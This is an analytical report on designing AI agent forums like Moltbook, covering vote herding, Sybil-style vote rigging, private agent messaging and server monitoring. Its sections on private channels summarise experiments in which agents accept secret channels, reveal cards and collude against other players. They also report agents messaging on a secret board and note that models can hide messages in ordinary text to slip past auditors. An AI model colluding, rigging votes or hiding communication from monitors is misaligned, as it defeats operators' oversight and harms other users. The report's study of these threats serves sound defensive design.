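Agents rarely downvote, which is a clearer difference from human forums. Only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments had a downvote. Posts had 19,340 downvotes, about 0.6% of all votes on posts, whereas downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes on Reddit. In De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's latest data, which run to 6 October, downvotes made up 0.31% of 13.5 million votes, so agents didn't become more critical after the launch period.

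Votes did little to punish abuse. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled posts and comments as harmful or harmless and found that the ten authors with the most harmful content had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. One author received 165 of those downvotes. The ten had 368 upvotes for every downvote, compared with 189 for the average author in the sample.

These authors' upvote total overstates their popularity because they wrote so much. Dividing their harmful output by its share of their total gives an estimate of 276,000 posts and comments. These received about 0.3 upvotes each, compared with about 0.9 across the whole sample. Despite this lower approval, agents almost never objected to these authors.

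Upvotes also went to a small minority of posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites an early analysis by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10% of posts held 96.64% of upvotes, a more unequal distribution than is usual in human social and economic systems. That figure is probably too high for later months. It implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.866, on a scale of inequality from 0 (all shares are equal) to nearly 1 (one holder has everything). Zerhoudi and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.776 for posts over 40 days, which means that the top 10% held at most about 88% of upvotes.

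In Moltbook's first twelve days, upvotes were much more concentrated than posting. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes and 0.601 for posting.

Karma was even less informative than votes on single posts. The median agent had 1 karma and the average was 29, but one account had about 235,000 with only four posts in the dataset. No post had more than 7,858 upvotes, so its four posts could account for at most about 31,000 of that. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that somebody allocated the karma from outside. Deleted posts, the voting fault that one agent publicised, or edits to the exposed database could also explain it, and nobody has established the cause.

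They also conclude that votes did not reflect quality, because upvotes barely correlated with a post's length (r = 0.063) or with whether it contained a link (r = 0.018). Length and links are poor measures of quality, since a long post can be worthless. The conclusion may well be true, but testing it would require people to rate a sample of posts without seeing the votes.

### Upvotes and the size of discussions

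On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that on Moltbook, average upvotes grew in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, so posts with ten times as many comments had about six times as many upvotes. The number of direct replies to a post grew almost in proportion to its total number of comments, as on Reddit.

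They tested four possible explanations and rejected all of them:

- Large discussions might attract more downvotes. But subtracting downvotes from upvotes, or adding them, left the exponent at 0.79.
- Agents might vote for well-known authors whatever the size of the discussion. But among authors with similar karma or similar numbers of followers, the exponent was still between 0.67 and 0.91.
- Upvotes might stop arriving before comments do. But a day after publication, posts had 99.4% of the upvotes and 98.3% of the comments that they would have after three days. Comparing posts of the same age gave an even lower exponent, about 0.67.
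- Large discussions might be arguments, which attract replies but little approval. But discussions with more words of agreement than disagreement had a slightly lower exponent than the rest.

None of these tests accounts for agents that comment repeatedly. An account can add any number of comments to a thread but can presumably upvote the post only once. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia removed posts where the number of distinct commenters was less than 20% of the number of comments. A post with 100 comments from 20 accounts would have stayed in the data, and those accounts could have given it at most 20 upvotes. Counting commenters instead of comments would show whether this explains the gap.

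### Why agents rarely voted and almost never objected

Moltbook's instructions may not have asked for votes clearly enough. Zerhoudi and colleagues prefer this explanation for comments, citing the slight rise in comment upvotes after the March rewrite.

Telling agents what others usually do can strongly affect how often they like posts. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 558 agents on a small model, Qwen-8B, in a simulation of the Chinese microblogging site Weibo. Each agent could read, like, repost or quote the posts it saw. When the prompt gave no information about what others usually did, likes made up 4.1% to 9.5% of actions, depending on how many posts each agent saw. The share rose to 14.5% to 24.8% when the prompt described liking as the typical response, and fell to 0.1% to 2.9% when it described reposting as typical.

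One sentence in the prompt about what is normal can thus multiply votes or nearly eliminate them. But an operator that gets more votes this way doesn't necessarily learn more about the posts, because the agents may just be following the prompt. Without a stated norm, the odds that an agent responded to a post were 73% lower when it saw about 33 posts at a time instead of 7.

Language models also tend to agree with what they read. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, simulated an experiment in which one early upvote had made people 32% more likely to upvote a comment. Twelve simulated readers, one after another, saw a comment proposing longer library hours during exams and could upvote it, downvote it or abstain. The comment started with a score of 0, +1 or −1, and all twelve readers upvoted it in every case, including in repeated runs. They suggest that training models to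 please users caused this. However, longer library hours are hard to object to, so the result is weak evidence of how agents would vote on a scam or an insult.

Agreeableness could explain why Moltbook has so few downvotes, but not why most comments have no upvotes, because an agreeable agent that voted on a comment would upvote it. A combination of the two explanations, in which the instructions affect whether an agent votes and the model's agreeableness affects which way it votes, fits the data better.

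The votes could also come from a few owners who control many accounts. This was possible because the exposed database had 88 registered accounts per owner. Outsiders cannot test it directly because Moltbook's API gives the number of votes but not who cast them, as Price and colleagues point out. Vote rigging would produce the concentration of upvotes and the unexplained karma, but ordinary popularity also concentrates votes. Rigging wouldn't explain the comments without upvotes either, since owners with spare accounts have no reason not to vote with them.

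Moltbook could use its own records to check whether a post is popular or its votes were rigged, by counting the owners of the agents that upvoted it. A post with 1,000 upvotes is popular if they come from 900 owners' agents, but almost certainly rigged if they come from 12 owners' agents.

### Do agents follow the vote count?

Votes from distinct, honest agents can still mislead if each agent copies earlier votes. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unknown songs, with or without seeing how many others had downloaded each one.

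1. The researchers generated 48 new songs and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics, as text.
2. Each agent saw all the titles, picked four songs to read, and recommended as many of the four as it liked.
3. In one group of 1,440 agents, nobody saw what the others had recommended. This showed which songs the model liked when it judged alone.
4. In eight separate groups of 720, agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, with the titles in random order. In eight more groups, the most recommended songs also came first.
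5. They repeated the whole procedure with 13 models, for a total of 168,480 agents.

All 13 models followed the counts. On average, the models' recommendations moved about nine times as far from independent judgment as people's downloads had in Music Lab when the songs were listed in random order, and about four times as far when they were sorted by popularity. (Distance was measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.) Sorting the list increased the effect in 12 of the 13 models. For every model, when the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later results better than the songs' independent appeal did.

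People in Music Lab gradually corrected early mistakes. In 15 of the 16 groups that saw download counts, the ranking was closer to people's independent preferences in the second half than in the first. The agents showed no consistent correction, although longer runs might have produced some.

The comparison with people is loose, because the people listened to real songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and gave recommendations. More capable models herded less. GPT-5 was close to the human level when the list was sorted, and the newest models would probably herd even less. But a forum will contain many agents running on cheap models, which followed the counts most.

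Hashemi's results also seem to conflict with those of Zheng and colleagues, whose agents ignored the starting score. The results probably differ because Hashemi's agents had to choose four songs out of 48, while Zheng's agents each judged one comment and had no reason to be selective. An agent that reads a long feed and answers a few posts is more like the agents in the song experiment.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) raises a more general objection to herding experiments. In many of them, the prompt includes how many of the agent's peers chose an answer, which resembles classic psychology experiments so closely that advanced models recognise the purpose. When agents instead met the same opinions in a round-table discussion, herding fell sharply and in some set-ups disappeared. This is a strong objection to using agents as stand-ins for people, but it matters less for a forum that shows agents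 a score beside each post. The round-table result does suggest that agents would copy each other less in a discussion without visible scores.

Ranking by votes also affects what agents write. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) describes 448 trials with seven model variants, in which agents wrote short posts and voted on each other's. Feeds ranked by these votes made the vocabulary of the final posts more similar on every topic. Whether minority views also disappeared depended on the model, and the results for the larger variants were inconclusive. In the same trials, spreading a message across several accounts had no reliable advantage when readers saw it equally often. Extra accounts may therefore help an attacker mainly by getting a post seen more often.

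An operator can reduce herding by leaving scores out of the API's responses, or by adding them only after an agent has voted. The server can still use the scores to sort the feed, but the order of posts also hints at what is popular. Hashemi and colleagues did not test a sorted list without scores.

### Why fake accounts can raise a score

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, studied systems that turn a network of approval between accounts into a reputation score for each one. They call a system symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links and not on which accounts are involved. Moltbook's karma is symmetric in this sense, because an upvote counts the same whoever casts it. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric system can withstand Sybil attacks, apart from useless ones such as giving everybody the same score. The proof is short:

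1. The attacker creates one fake account for every account in the network.
2. The fake accounts approve of each other in exactly the same pattern as the real ones.
3. The network now contains two identical halves. Since only the pattern counts, each fake account must have the same score as the account it copies.
4. The attacker therefore owns an account with the same score as the most respected member.

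An attacker would need about 2.9 million registrations to copy all of Moltbook, but only three fake upvotes to exceed the average post's 2.4. The proof rules out every formula that treats accounts alike, including complicated ones that give more weight to votes from well-regarded accounts.

To limit the influence of fake accounts, a system can measure reputation from accounts the operator already trusts. Each link of trust is like a pipe with a fixed capacity, and an account's score is like the amount of water that can reach it from the trusted accounts. An attacker can connect any number of fake accounts to its own, but all of their water has to come through the few pipes that honest members have connected to the attacker. Cheng and Friedman showed that fake accounts can't raise the attacker's score in such a system.

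If the system calculates each account's score separately, 88 fake accounts could each reach the limit, and their votes would add up. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) solves this by sending all the votes on an item through the network at the same time. The fake accounts then have to share the same few connections, so the number of false votes that count depends mainly on how many honest members have linked to the attacker.

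### One owner with 88 agents against 100 owners

Suppose 100 independent owners each run one agent, and all of these agents prefer post A. Another owner runs 88 agents and orders them to upvote post B. The table shows the result if all 100 independent agents vote and if only 30 do. The second case is more realistic on a forum where most content gets no votes.

The rules need some assumptions. Under karma weighting, a vote counts as many times as the voter has karma. Everyone starts with 1, and the 88 agents have first upvoted one post by each of the others, raising each agent's karma to 88. Under trust weighting, each of the 100 owners has one link from a trusted member, and the owner of the 88 agents has persuaded three members to link to them. Under quadratic voting, casting *n* votes for the same post uses *n*² credits from a budget of 100, and the independent agents cast one vote each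 to save credits for other posts.

| Counting rule | Post A, all 100 vote | Post A, 30 vote | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per account | 100 | 30 | 88 |
| Votes weighted by karma | 100 | 30 | 7,744 |
| One vote per owner | 100 | 30 | 1 |
| Votes weighted by trust | 100 | 30 | 3 |
| Fee of 1 cent per vote | 100 | 30 | 88, for 88 cents |
| Quadratic voting, 100 credits per account | 100 | 30 | 880 |
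| Quadratic voting, 100 credits per owner | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| One vote per account, with a reason | 100 | 30 | 88, with 88 reasons |

With one vote per account, post B wins whenever fewer than 88 of the 100 independent agents vote. Voting early would make the attack even more effective, because later agents that favor posts with more votes would add real votes to the false ones. The same 88 agents could also bury any ordinary post with downvotes, which almost no other agents cast.

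### Choosing a voting system

A platform without votes can order posts by time, show a random sample, or rank posts by quality scores from a model. Agents then can't rig votes or follow the vote count. Scoring also takes few tokens. At 500 tokens a post, scoring 20,000 posts a day would take 10 million tokens, about as much as two agents use in a day if they visit every 30 minutes with their full conversation history. But a post could contain an injected instruction to give it the top score, and the operator's choice of model and prompt would determine what everybody reads.

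Under a **one vote per owner** rule, an owner with 88 agents gets a single vote, which the agents can split into fractions if they disagree. The rule only works if the platform knows who owns each agent. On Moltbook, the many unclaimed accounts would lose their votes, though they could still read and post. Counting each X account as one owner would not stop a determined attacker, who could probably buy 88 X accounts for less than $100.

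**Votes weighted by trust.** Zerhoudi and colleagues list the lack of trust-weighted voting among Moltbook's weaknesses. To weight votes by trust, the operator has to choose the first trusted accounts, such as moderators or owners whose identity it has checked, which gives those accounts a lot of influence over what others see. Honest newcomers have no influence until a member links to them. An operator shouldn't use karma as a measure of trust, as the table shows. The five Moltbook accounts with the most karma held 551,000, roughly a sixth of the total, although they averaged only ten posts each.

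Charging a fee for each vote makes large-scale rigging more expensive but also discourages honest agents, whose owners gain nothing from voting. Quadratic voting, in which n votes on a post cost n² credits, lets members show how strongly they feel, but it makes Sybil attacks more attractive. One account would pay 7,744 credits for 88 votes on a post, while 88 accounts casting one vote each would pay 88 in total. Quadratic voting is therefore safe only if the platform can identify the accounts' owners.

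A simpler measure is to give each agent a daily allowance of votes. If agents upvote everything, as in the library experiment, the votes can't rank anything, and an allowance would force them to choose. The operator should limit votes but not reading. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, the agents followed the counts less, probably because they relied less on popularity to decide what to read.

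**Votes that need a stated reason.** Having to write a reason makes an agent process the post before voting. It also helps the operator check votes, because a reason that mentions nothing in the post suggests that the voter didn't read it. The requirement would stop simple scripts, but a language model can write 88 different, plausible reasons for very little money.

Showing the reasons to other agents could make matters worse. *Herd Behavior* (2025), by Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, found that agents were most likely to give up their own answers when they saw both the choices and the reasons of their peers. Published reasons would also give attackers another place to inject instructions. The operator should therefore store the reasons privately and use them only to check votes.

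## Private messages between agents

A messaging endpoint lets an agent send text to one account of its choice, whereas an agent that posts on a forum can't choose who reads the post. Messaging is also a much more reliable way to reach a particular agent, because a post on a busy feed may drop off the list of newest posts within about a minute, while a message stays in the inbox until the recipient's next visit.

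Other agents also cannot see a private message, so only the recipient can question it. Agents often fail to do so, as with the false cancellations in the scheduling experiments by Chugh and colleagues. When an attacker posts in public, some of the agents that reply object or warn others, and later readers can see the warning.

A platform can help recipients by giving them something to check claims against. In *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), several agents repeated a false claim that a colleague was away. Other agents believed it in 8 of 40 cases, but in none of 40 when they could also see a fixed record of the colleague's real availability.

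Agents that message each other one to one can also send many unnecessary messages. In experiments by Chugh and colleagues, two agents running GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of 162 messages to book one 30-minute meeting, because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other after the booking. The average was 19 when one of the two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 instead. For meetings of several people, a shared group channel cut messages by a factor of 3 to 25. It did not reliably help the agents agree on a time, and larger groups with a Claude organiser agreed less often in a shared channel than through one-to-one messages.

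### The conversations exposed at Moltbook

The database that Moltbook left open on 31 January 2026 contained 4,060 private conversations between agents. Wiz found that Moltbook had stored them without encryption or access controls, and that some contained credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys. A stranger could have used such a key to run models at its owner's expense.

This shows that at least some agents put secrets into messages that a third party stores. It is unclear how common this was, because Wiz didn't report how many conversations contained credentials. Wiz also didn't report testing the keys, and a language model can invent a key that looks real. It is also unclear whether agents or users decided to share the keys, since Wiz describes them in one place as shared between agents and in another as shared by users who assumed the messages were private.

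Closing the table did not fully protect the messages, because anyone who had already copied an agent's API key could have kept reading its inbox until Moltbook replaced the key.

The exposed conversations are not evidence of secret coordination. Posts in which agents discussed how to speak privately attracted a lot of attention in the launch week, and the exposed messages might have shown whether agents were plotting, but Wiz published no analysis of what the agents discussed and deleted its copy of the data. There were also few conversations. If each had two participants, they involved at most 8,120 accounts, about 0.5% of the 1.5 million then registered.

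Even a message that proposed a conspiracy would be hard to interpret. *When Agents Talk* points out that owners write the files that define an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so harmful activity may not reflect the agent's own intent.

### Experiments with private channels

Two recent experiments gave agents a private channel and measured how they used it. The results differed, mainly because the agents were competing in one experiment and were supposed to cooperate in the other.

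Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, used games with four players. One was Liar's Bar, a card game in which players bluff about their cards and the next player can challenge the bluff. The experiment had two stages:

1. The researchers offered an agent a secret channel to one other player and described it as unfair to the rest. The agent could refuse without any penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, who could also refuse. They made this offer 100 or 500 times to each of 12 models.
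2. Agents running four small open models then played with the channel, and the researchers compared these games with games that had no secret tool.

Ten of the 12 models always accepted a private channel that was described to them as unfair. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused it, but when the researchers described the same channel without calling it unfair, Claude accepted it every time and Qwen 58% of the time. When the offer instead raised ethical concerns, none of the eight larger models accepted more than 3% of the time.

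With the private channel, partners challenged other players' claims in 30.7% of cases, compared with 97.6% without it, and their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game. Of 1,869 private messages, 79.6% revealed the sender's cards and 73.7% contained a promise not to challenge the partner.

This is good evidence that agents will use a private channel against others when the rules reward it, but weaker evidence of what they would do on a forum. The offer suggested an alliance, the game had winners and losers, and the models that played were much smaller than current ones.

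Nakamura and colleagues tested a more neutral situation, in which nothing in the prompt suggested that agents should collude. Teams of agents had to divide up work, such as software tasks, so that the whole team did well. In the control runs, all the agents talked in one public channel. In the test runs, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, which the prompt described in the same way as the public one. The researchers ran 19 models, each with the same ten starting conditions with and without the private channel.

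A language model rated the agents' conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and the rating rose by 0.51 on average when the private channel was present (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Actions were measured separately, by how much better the two agents did than their teammates, relative to the best each could have done. This advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the private channel may have had no effect on it.

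Nakamura and colleagues also report that 11 of 19 models (57.89%) gained some advantage from the channel, which they count as collusion in action. Chance alone would produce nine or ten. They found a significant gain for GPT-4.1 mini in a longer test with 50 starting conditions, but they had picked that model because its first result was high.

The increase in collusive talk may also be less serious than it sounds. On the simplest of the three rating scales, a 2 meant mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one example message from the paper, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that the partner choose another so they don't duplicate work, which looks like good teamwork. The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having a second channel.

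How many safeguards private messages need therefore depends on what two agents could gain by agreeing in private. On a discussion forum, they usually gain little. Private messages need more safeguards in a marketplace, where sellers could agree on prices, and in a ranked forum, where agents could trade votes.

Agents may also find a channel that nobody meant to give them. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a secret board.

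### Who may start a conversation

The simplest rule lets any account message any other. It suits a support desk, but on a forum it gives spammers and attackers direct access to every agent. A stricter platform can require the recipient's consent, or allow messages only between agents that follow each other or have the same owner.

According to MCPBundles' *Moltbook Dm Send Request*, two agents on Moltbook can exchange private messages only after one sends a request and the other agent's owner approves it. The request can be addressed to the other agent's name or to its owner's X handle. *Module dm* on docs.rs, which documents software that connects agents to Moltbook's API, lists separate actions for sending a request, approving or rejecting it, and reading and sending messages.

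The approval may be weaker than this suggests, because MCPBundles also offers agents an action that approves a request, with the advice that the owner "should typically decide". If Moltbook accepts an approval sent with the agent's key, its server can't verify that the owner made the decision. The approval requirement is then soft guidance rather than a hard constraint. To get real approval, a platform has to ask the owner on a page that requires the owner's own login.

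This would take up owners' time, and many would probably start approving everything if requests came often. As a compromise, the platform could let agents accept requests from accounts they have already talked to in public and ask the owner only about strangers. As with comments, the platform should cap requests per owner, not per agent.

A contact request can itself carry an attack. If it includes a free-text introduction, the recipient's agent reads a stranger's text before anyone has approved the contact. Platforms can avoid this by having the sender choose a reason from a short, fixed list.

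After approval, both agents can write freely. The sender can mark a message as needing an answer from the other agent's owner, which is useful when an honest agent needs the owner to make a decision, such as whether to accept a price. An attacker will leave the mark off, so the recipient's software should also refer certain requests to the owner on its own, including any request for a credential.

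Requiring the other agent's consent gives some protection even when owners aren't involved. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a secret channel, but only 30% of its own offers led to one, because it usually invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always refused. This protection depends on which models the other agents run, and Claude might have accepted a neutrally worded invitation.

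### Bots on Telegram, Discord and Slack

Platforms built for people have had to decide whether bots may talk to each other and how much of people's conversations bots may read.

Telegram changed its rules on messages between bots in an update that The Tech Outlook (2026) dates to May 2026. Bots there normally don't receive messages from other bots. Under the new rules in Telegram's *Bot-to-bot communication*, two bots can message each other privately only if both developers have switched on a special mode. In a group, only one of the developers needs to have switched it on, and a bot then receives messages from the other bot that reply to it or address a command to it. Bots with wider access to the group can receive more messages.

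The two-sided consent has an exception. If a person connects a bot to their own account, the bot can write to other bots in the chats the person has opened to it, and only the sending bot needs the special mode.

Telegram warns developers that two bots can answer each other forever. It recommends that they discard repeated messages, limit the message rate per chat and per bot, and set a maximum length and time for each exchange. A platform operator could also enforce these limits on its servers. A cap of 20 messages per conversation per hour would have stopped the thank-you loops between the GPT-5.4 agents and still let them book the meeting.

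The same Telegram update lets people call a "guest" bot into a chat that it hasn't joined. The bot sees only the message that tags it and the replies to that message, according to Telegram's *Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles*. It can't see who is in the chat. Guest bots don't work in Telegram's secret chats, which are end-to-end encrypted.

On Discord, a bot needs a special permission, called the Message Content intent, to receive the text of ordinary messages in a server. Without it, the bot still learns that somebody has posted a message, but the text field is empty. Discord's *You might not need a privileged intent* recommends narrower methods, such as commands addressed to the bot or a menu that lets a user select one message to send to it.

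Discord tightened its review of this permission on 10 June 2026. A bot now needs approval once more than 10,000 different users can see it, according to Discord's *Getting started with privileged intent review*. The old threshold was 100 servers. The developer has to justify the access, explain how long the bot keeps stored data, and reapply every year.

Below the threshold, a developer can turn the permission on without Discord's approval. A personal AI agent connected to a few servers will nearly always be below it, so Discord doesn't review most such agents, and the people who run each server have to decide whether to admit them.

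On Slack, a bot needs separate permissions to read public channels, private channels and direct messages, and each covers only conversations that the bot belongs to. *A better DM experience for your Slack agent* (Hernandez, 2026) describes a recent change that puts conversations with an agent among a user's ordinary direct messages. New apps get this design automatically, and administrators can switch it off for each app. The design is convenient, but it makes it easier for users to forget that they are messaging a company's software.

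Whether agents on Slack answer each other can depend on their developers. In July 2026, Agno, a framework for building agents, added a setting that lets its Slack agents respond to other agents. Agno announced the setting in *Let Slack agents talk to each other* (2026) as a way for agents to hand work to each other in a shared channel.

### Three designs and what a monitor can see

An operator that offers private messages has to decide who can read them. One option is to store them as readable text. Nookplot, a network for agents, keeps all direct messages in its own database, as Moltbook did.

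In the second design, the sender's software encrypts each message with keys that only the two agents and their owners have, so the operator passes on text it can't read.

The third design is end-to-end encryption between the agents alone. *moltline* (promptrotator) describes a messaging add-on for Moltbook agents that keeps the keys and message history on the agent's own machine. An owner who runs the agent at home could still open that history, so this design may hide little from a determined owner. It hides more from the owner if a company hosts the agent, because the owner may have no access to the machine.

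| | Readable by the platform | Readable only by the owners | End-to-end encrypted between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the text | The operator, and usually the owners | The two owners | Whoever controls either agent's machine |
| Who can compare many conversations | The operator | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can see sender, receiver, time and size | The operator | The operator | Whoever delivers the messages |
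| Where a filter for credentials can run | On the server | In the owner's software | On the agent's machine |
| What a database leak exposes | All stored text | Message records | Message records |
| How the operator can investigate a complaint | It reads the conversation | An owner hands it over | A recipient hands it over |

An operator that encrypts private messages mainly loses the ability to compare many conversations. An agent's owner who reads one odd message can't know that 300 other agents received it.

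Even when messages are encrypted, the recipient can report one by passing it to the operator. If the sender's software signs each message, the operator can check that nobody altered it. This relies on the recipient noticing a problem, so it works better for scams than for collusion, where neither party has a reason to complain.

A designer should also check what "encrypted" means for a given service. ClawHub's *dm.bot Agent Messaging* describes dm.bot as an encrypted platform for agents, but dm.bot's server returns a private key when an agent signs up. If that key also decrypts the messages, the server has held it at least briefly, and users have to trust the company not to keep a copy.

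The operator must also choose how long to keep messages. Deleting them after 30 days is a reasonable default, but it would not have reduced the Moltbook exposure, because the site was only three days old. Deleting the text soon after delivery would have helped more, but it would also remove evidence for later complaints. The operator could keep conversations that somebody has reported.

### Privacy against inspection

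The main argument for privacy is that agents carry their owners' information. A message about a meeting can reveal a medical appointment, and one from a seller's agent may reveal the lowest price its owner would accept. An operator that can read these messages can misuse them, expose them as Moltbook did, or be forced to hand them to a government.

Moltbook's problem was missing access rules, which are much easier to add than encryption. But even good access rules don't protect users from the operator. For example, an operator that also runs the marketplace shouldn't know both sides' limits in a negotiation.

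The argument for inspecting private messages is that some abuse leaves no other evidence. Nakamura and colleagues tested inspection with two agents that they had told to collude, in 40 paired runs with and without an auditor. The auditor was a language model that read the private channel and reported any secret agreement on the public board. It reduced the colluders' average advantage by 89%, from 3.799 to 0.417. The confidence interval for the reduction was wide (0.709 to 6.055) but excluded zero.

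The strongest objection to inspecting private messages is that agents can avoid the inspected channel. They can use another messaging service, and researchers have shown that language models can hide a message inside ordinary-looking text, which an auditor might pass as harmless. Inspection will therefore miss agents that collude carefully, but the experiments with small models suggest that many agents would state their plans openly, and inspection can catch those.

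Inspection also has limits in detecting leaked secrets. A filter can easily find an API key because keys have a recognisable format. Private facts are much harder to find because agents tend to retell a task in their own words when they pass it on, as *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) notes. A filter that searches for the exact wording of a secret will miss most retellings.

A model could read all 4,060 exposed conversations with little compute. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, they total about 8 million tokens, less than two busy agents use in a day. To protect against injected instructions in the messages, the auditing model should be able to flag messages but take no other action.

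A forum like Moltbook has little need for secrecy between strangers' agents. It could reasonably keep messages readable by the platform, tell owners so plainly, block credentials before delivery, let a program do the routine reading, and log every time an employee opens a conversation. Marketplaces have a better case for messages that only owners can read, at least during negotiations, and both sides could hand over the record if there is a dispute. Full encryption makes most sense between agents whose owners already know each other, because those agents need less protection from strangers.

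### What message records reveal

An operator that can't read a message usually still knows who sent it, who received it, when, and how large it was. These records are easy to produce. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), a design for teams of coding agents, puts each message's author, type and time to the minute in its file name, so a supervisor can follow the traffic without opening the files.

The examples below are invented, but each pattern would be visible in the records alone.

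| Pattern in the records | Likely meaning | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One account sends 400 messages of the same size to 400 strangers in ten minutes | Spam or an attack | An announcement to customers |
| Two accounts exchange 160 short messages in an hour after a long gap | An acknowledgement loop | A detailed negotiation |
| One account messages 40 others, and 35 of them soon upvote the same post | A request for votes | All 40 belong to one project |
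| Twelve accounts message only each other | One owner with many accounts | A private team |

The first two patterns justify a limit on sending without further investigation, because the traffic is a problem whatever the messages contain. The others justify only a closer look. Timing is weaker evidence of coordination among agents than among people, since agents that wake on the same schedule often act at the same moment without having agreed to.

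The length of a private message indicates little about the sender's intent. In the logs of Nakamura and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short messages and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote long ones, so length may depend more on the model than on the conversation. A message that contains an API key can also be as short as a greeting.

Message records are sensitive too, because a list of which agents contacted a debt adviser or a clinic reveals a lot about their owners, even without the text. Discord treats records as less private than content. Bots without permission to read messages can still see when members send them, and Discord's *Visibility of Bot Data Access* also lists reactions and voice channel details among the data that bots can see. A platform for agents should protect message records better by hiding them from other members' agents and deleting them on a fixed schedule.

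## Monitoring: what to log and how to detect abuse

An operator can log much more than messages. On an API platform, every read, vote and post arrives as a separate request, and the server can log each one. Outside researchers see only what the API publishes, so they have had to guess at things that Moltbook could have looked up.

### What the server can record

| What to log | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
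|---|---|---|
| Account that the key belongs to | Which account acted | Whether the owner or a thief held the key |
| Owner on record | Which accounts belong to one party | Owners who registered under several names |
| Time of the request | Posting rates, schedules and bursts | Why the request came at that moment |
| Endpoint, and whether the server refused | The order of actions in a visit | What the agent did elsewhere |
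| Network address | Accounts that run on one machine | Strangers who rent from the same hosting company |
| Content, with earlier versions | Copies, injected instructions, leaked credentials | Who composed the text |
| Posts sent to the account before it wrote | What the agent had probably read | Text that it got from another source |

The log should hold an identifier for each account, never its API key, because anyone who obtained a log containing keys could act as those accounts.

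The last row is worth logging even though reads change nothing on the site. They far outnumber writes, but storing them takes little space. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook peaked at 33,790 active accounts a day. If each had made 48 visits that day with ten requests per visit, the log would have grown by about 16 million lines, or 5 gigabytes at 300 bytes a line.

Logging which posts each agent receives lets the operator find out whom a harmful post reached. If a moderator discovers a post that tells agents to follow a certain account, the operator can use the logs to list the agents that received the post and followed the account soon afterwards, and then warn their owners. Nobody can compile this list from public data, so researchers had to estimate obedience from replies.

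Reads also help to tell agents from simple scripts. The routine that Wilson and colleagues gave their agents starts with a request to /home, and the agents fetch posts before commenting on them. A script that only sends text leaves no reads. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of the comment-post pairs they classified, but they couldn't check whether the commenters had fetched the posts. Missing reads don't prove that an account is run by a simple script, because one program can read the site for a hundred accounts.

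The operator should also record its own faults, such as server outages. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, used a Moltbook archive that has 38,166 posts but no comments from a 41.7-hour period between 31 January and 2 February. Eziz had no record of when Moltbook's servers were running, so could not tell whether agents had stopped commenting or the archive had stopped collecting comments.

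The server doesn't receive the owner's prompt, which stays on the owner's computer, or proof of which model wrote a post. A person can also send exactly the same request as an agent, so the request alone doesn't show which of them sent it. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used Moltbook profiles that include a model name, but the accounts report it themselves. Only 1.5% of the profile descriptions that Zerhoudi and colleagues read named a model.

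An operator can use the log to investigate whether a person is directing an account, whether several accounts share an owner, and whether an account is doing harm. These are separate questions, because a researcher who types every post by hand may be harmless, a company may openly run twenty support agents, and a single agent with an honest owner can spread an injected instruction.

Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for social media in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*. "Coordinated behavior" means accounts act in an unusually similar way. "Coordinated inauthentic behavior" also requires deception, with fake accounts at the centre of the operation. People who share a joke or react to the same news can look coordinated without having arranged anything.

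### Is a person directing the account?

Li tried to answer this from posting times. The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 accounts over the fourteen days to 10 February 2026. Li reasoned that an agent on a heartbeat wakes at fixed intervals and so posts at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time.

Li's measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap. It is 0 for perfectly regular posting. It has no unit, so it can be used to compare an account that posts hourly with one that posts daily. Li left out comments, because agents may write them in reaction to others, and dropped gaps under one second as probable duplicates. Li scored only accounts with at least five posts.

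Two example accounts have five posts each. The first has gaps of 240, 238, 243 and 239 minutes between posts, with a mean of 240 and a standard deviation of about 1.9, so its coefficient of variation is about 0.01. The second has gaps of 5, 700, 12 and 300 minutes, with a mean of 254 and a standard deviation of 284, so its coefficient is about 1.1. Li would rate the first account autonomous and the second human-influenced.

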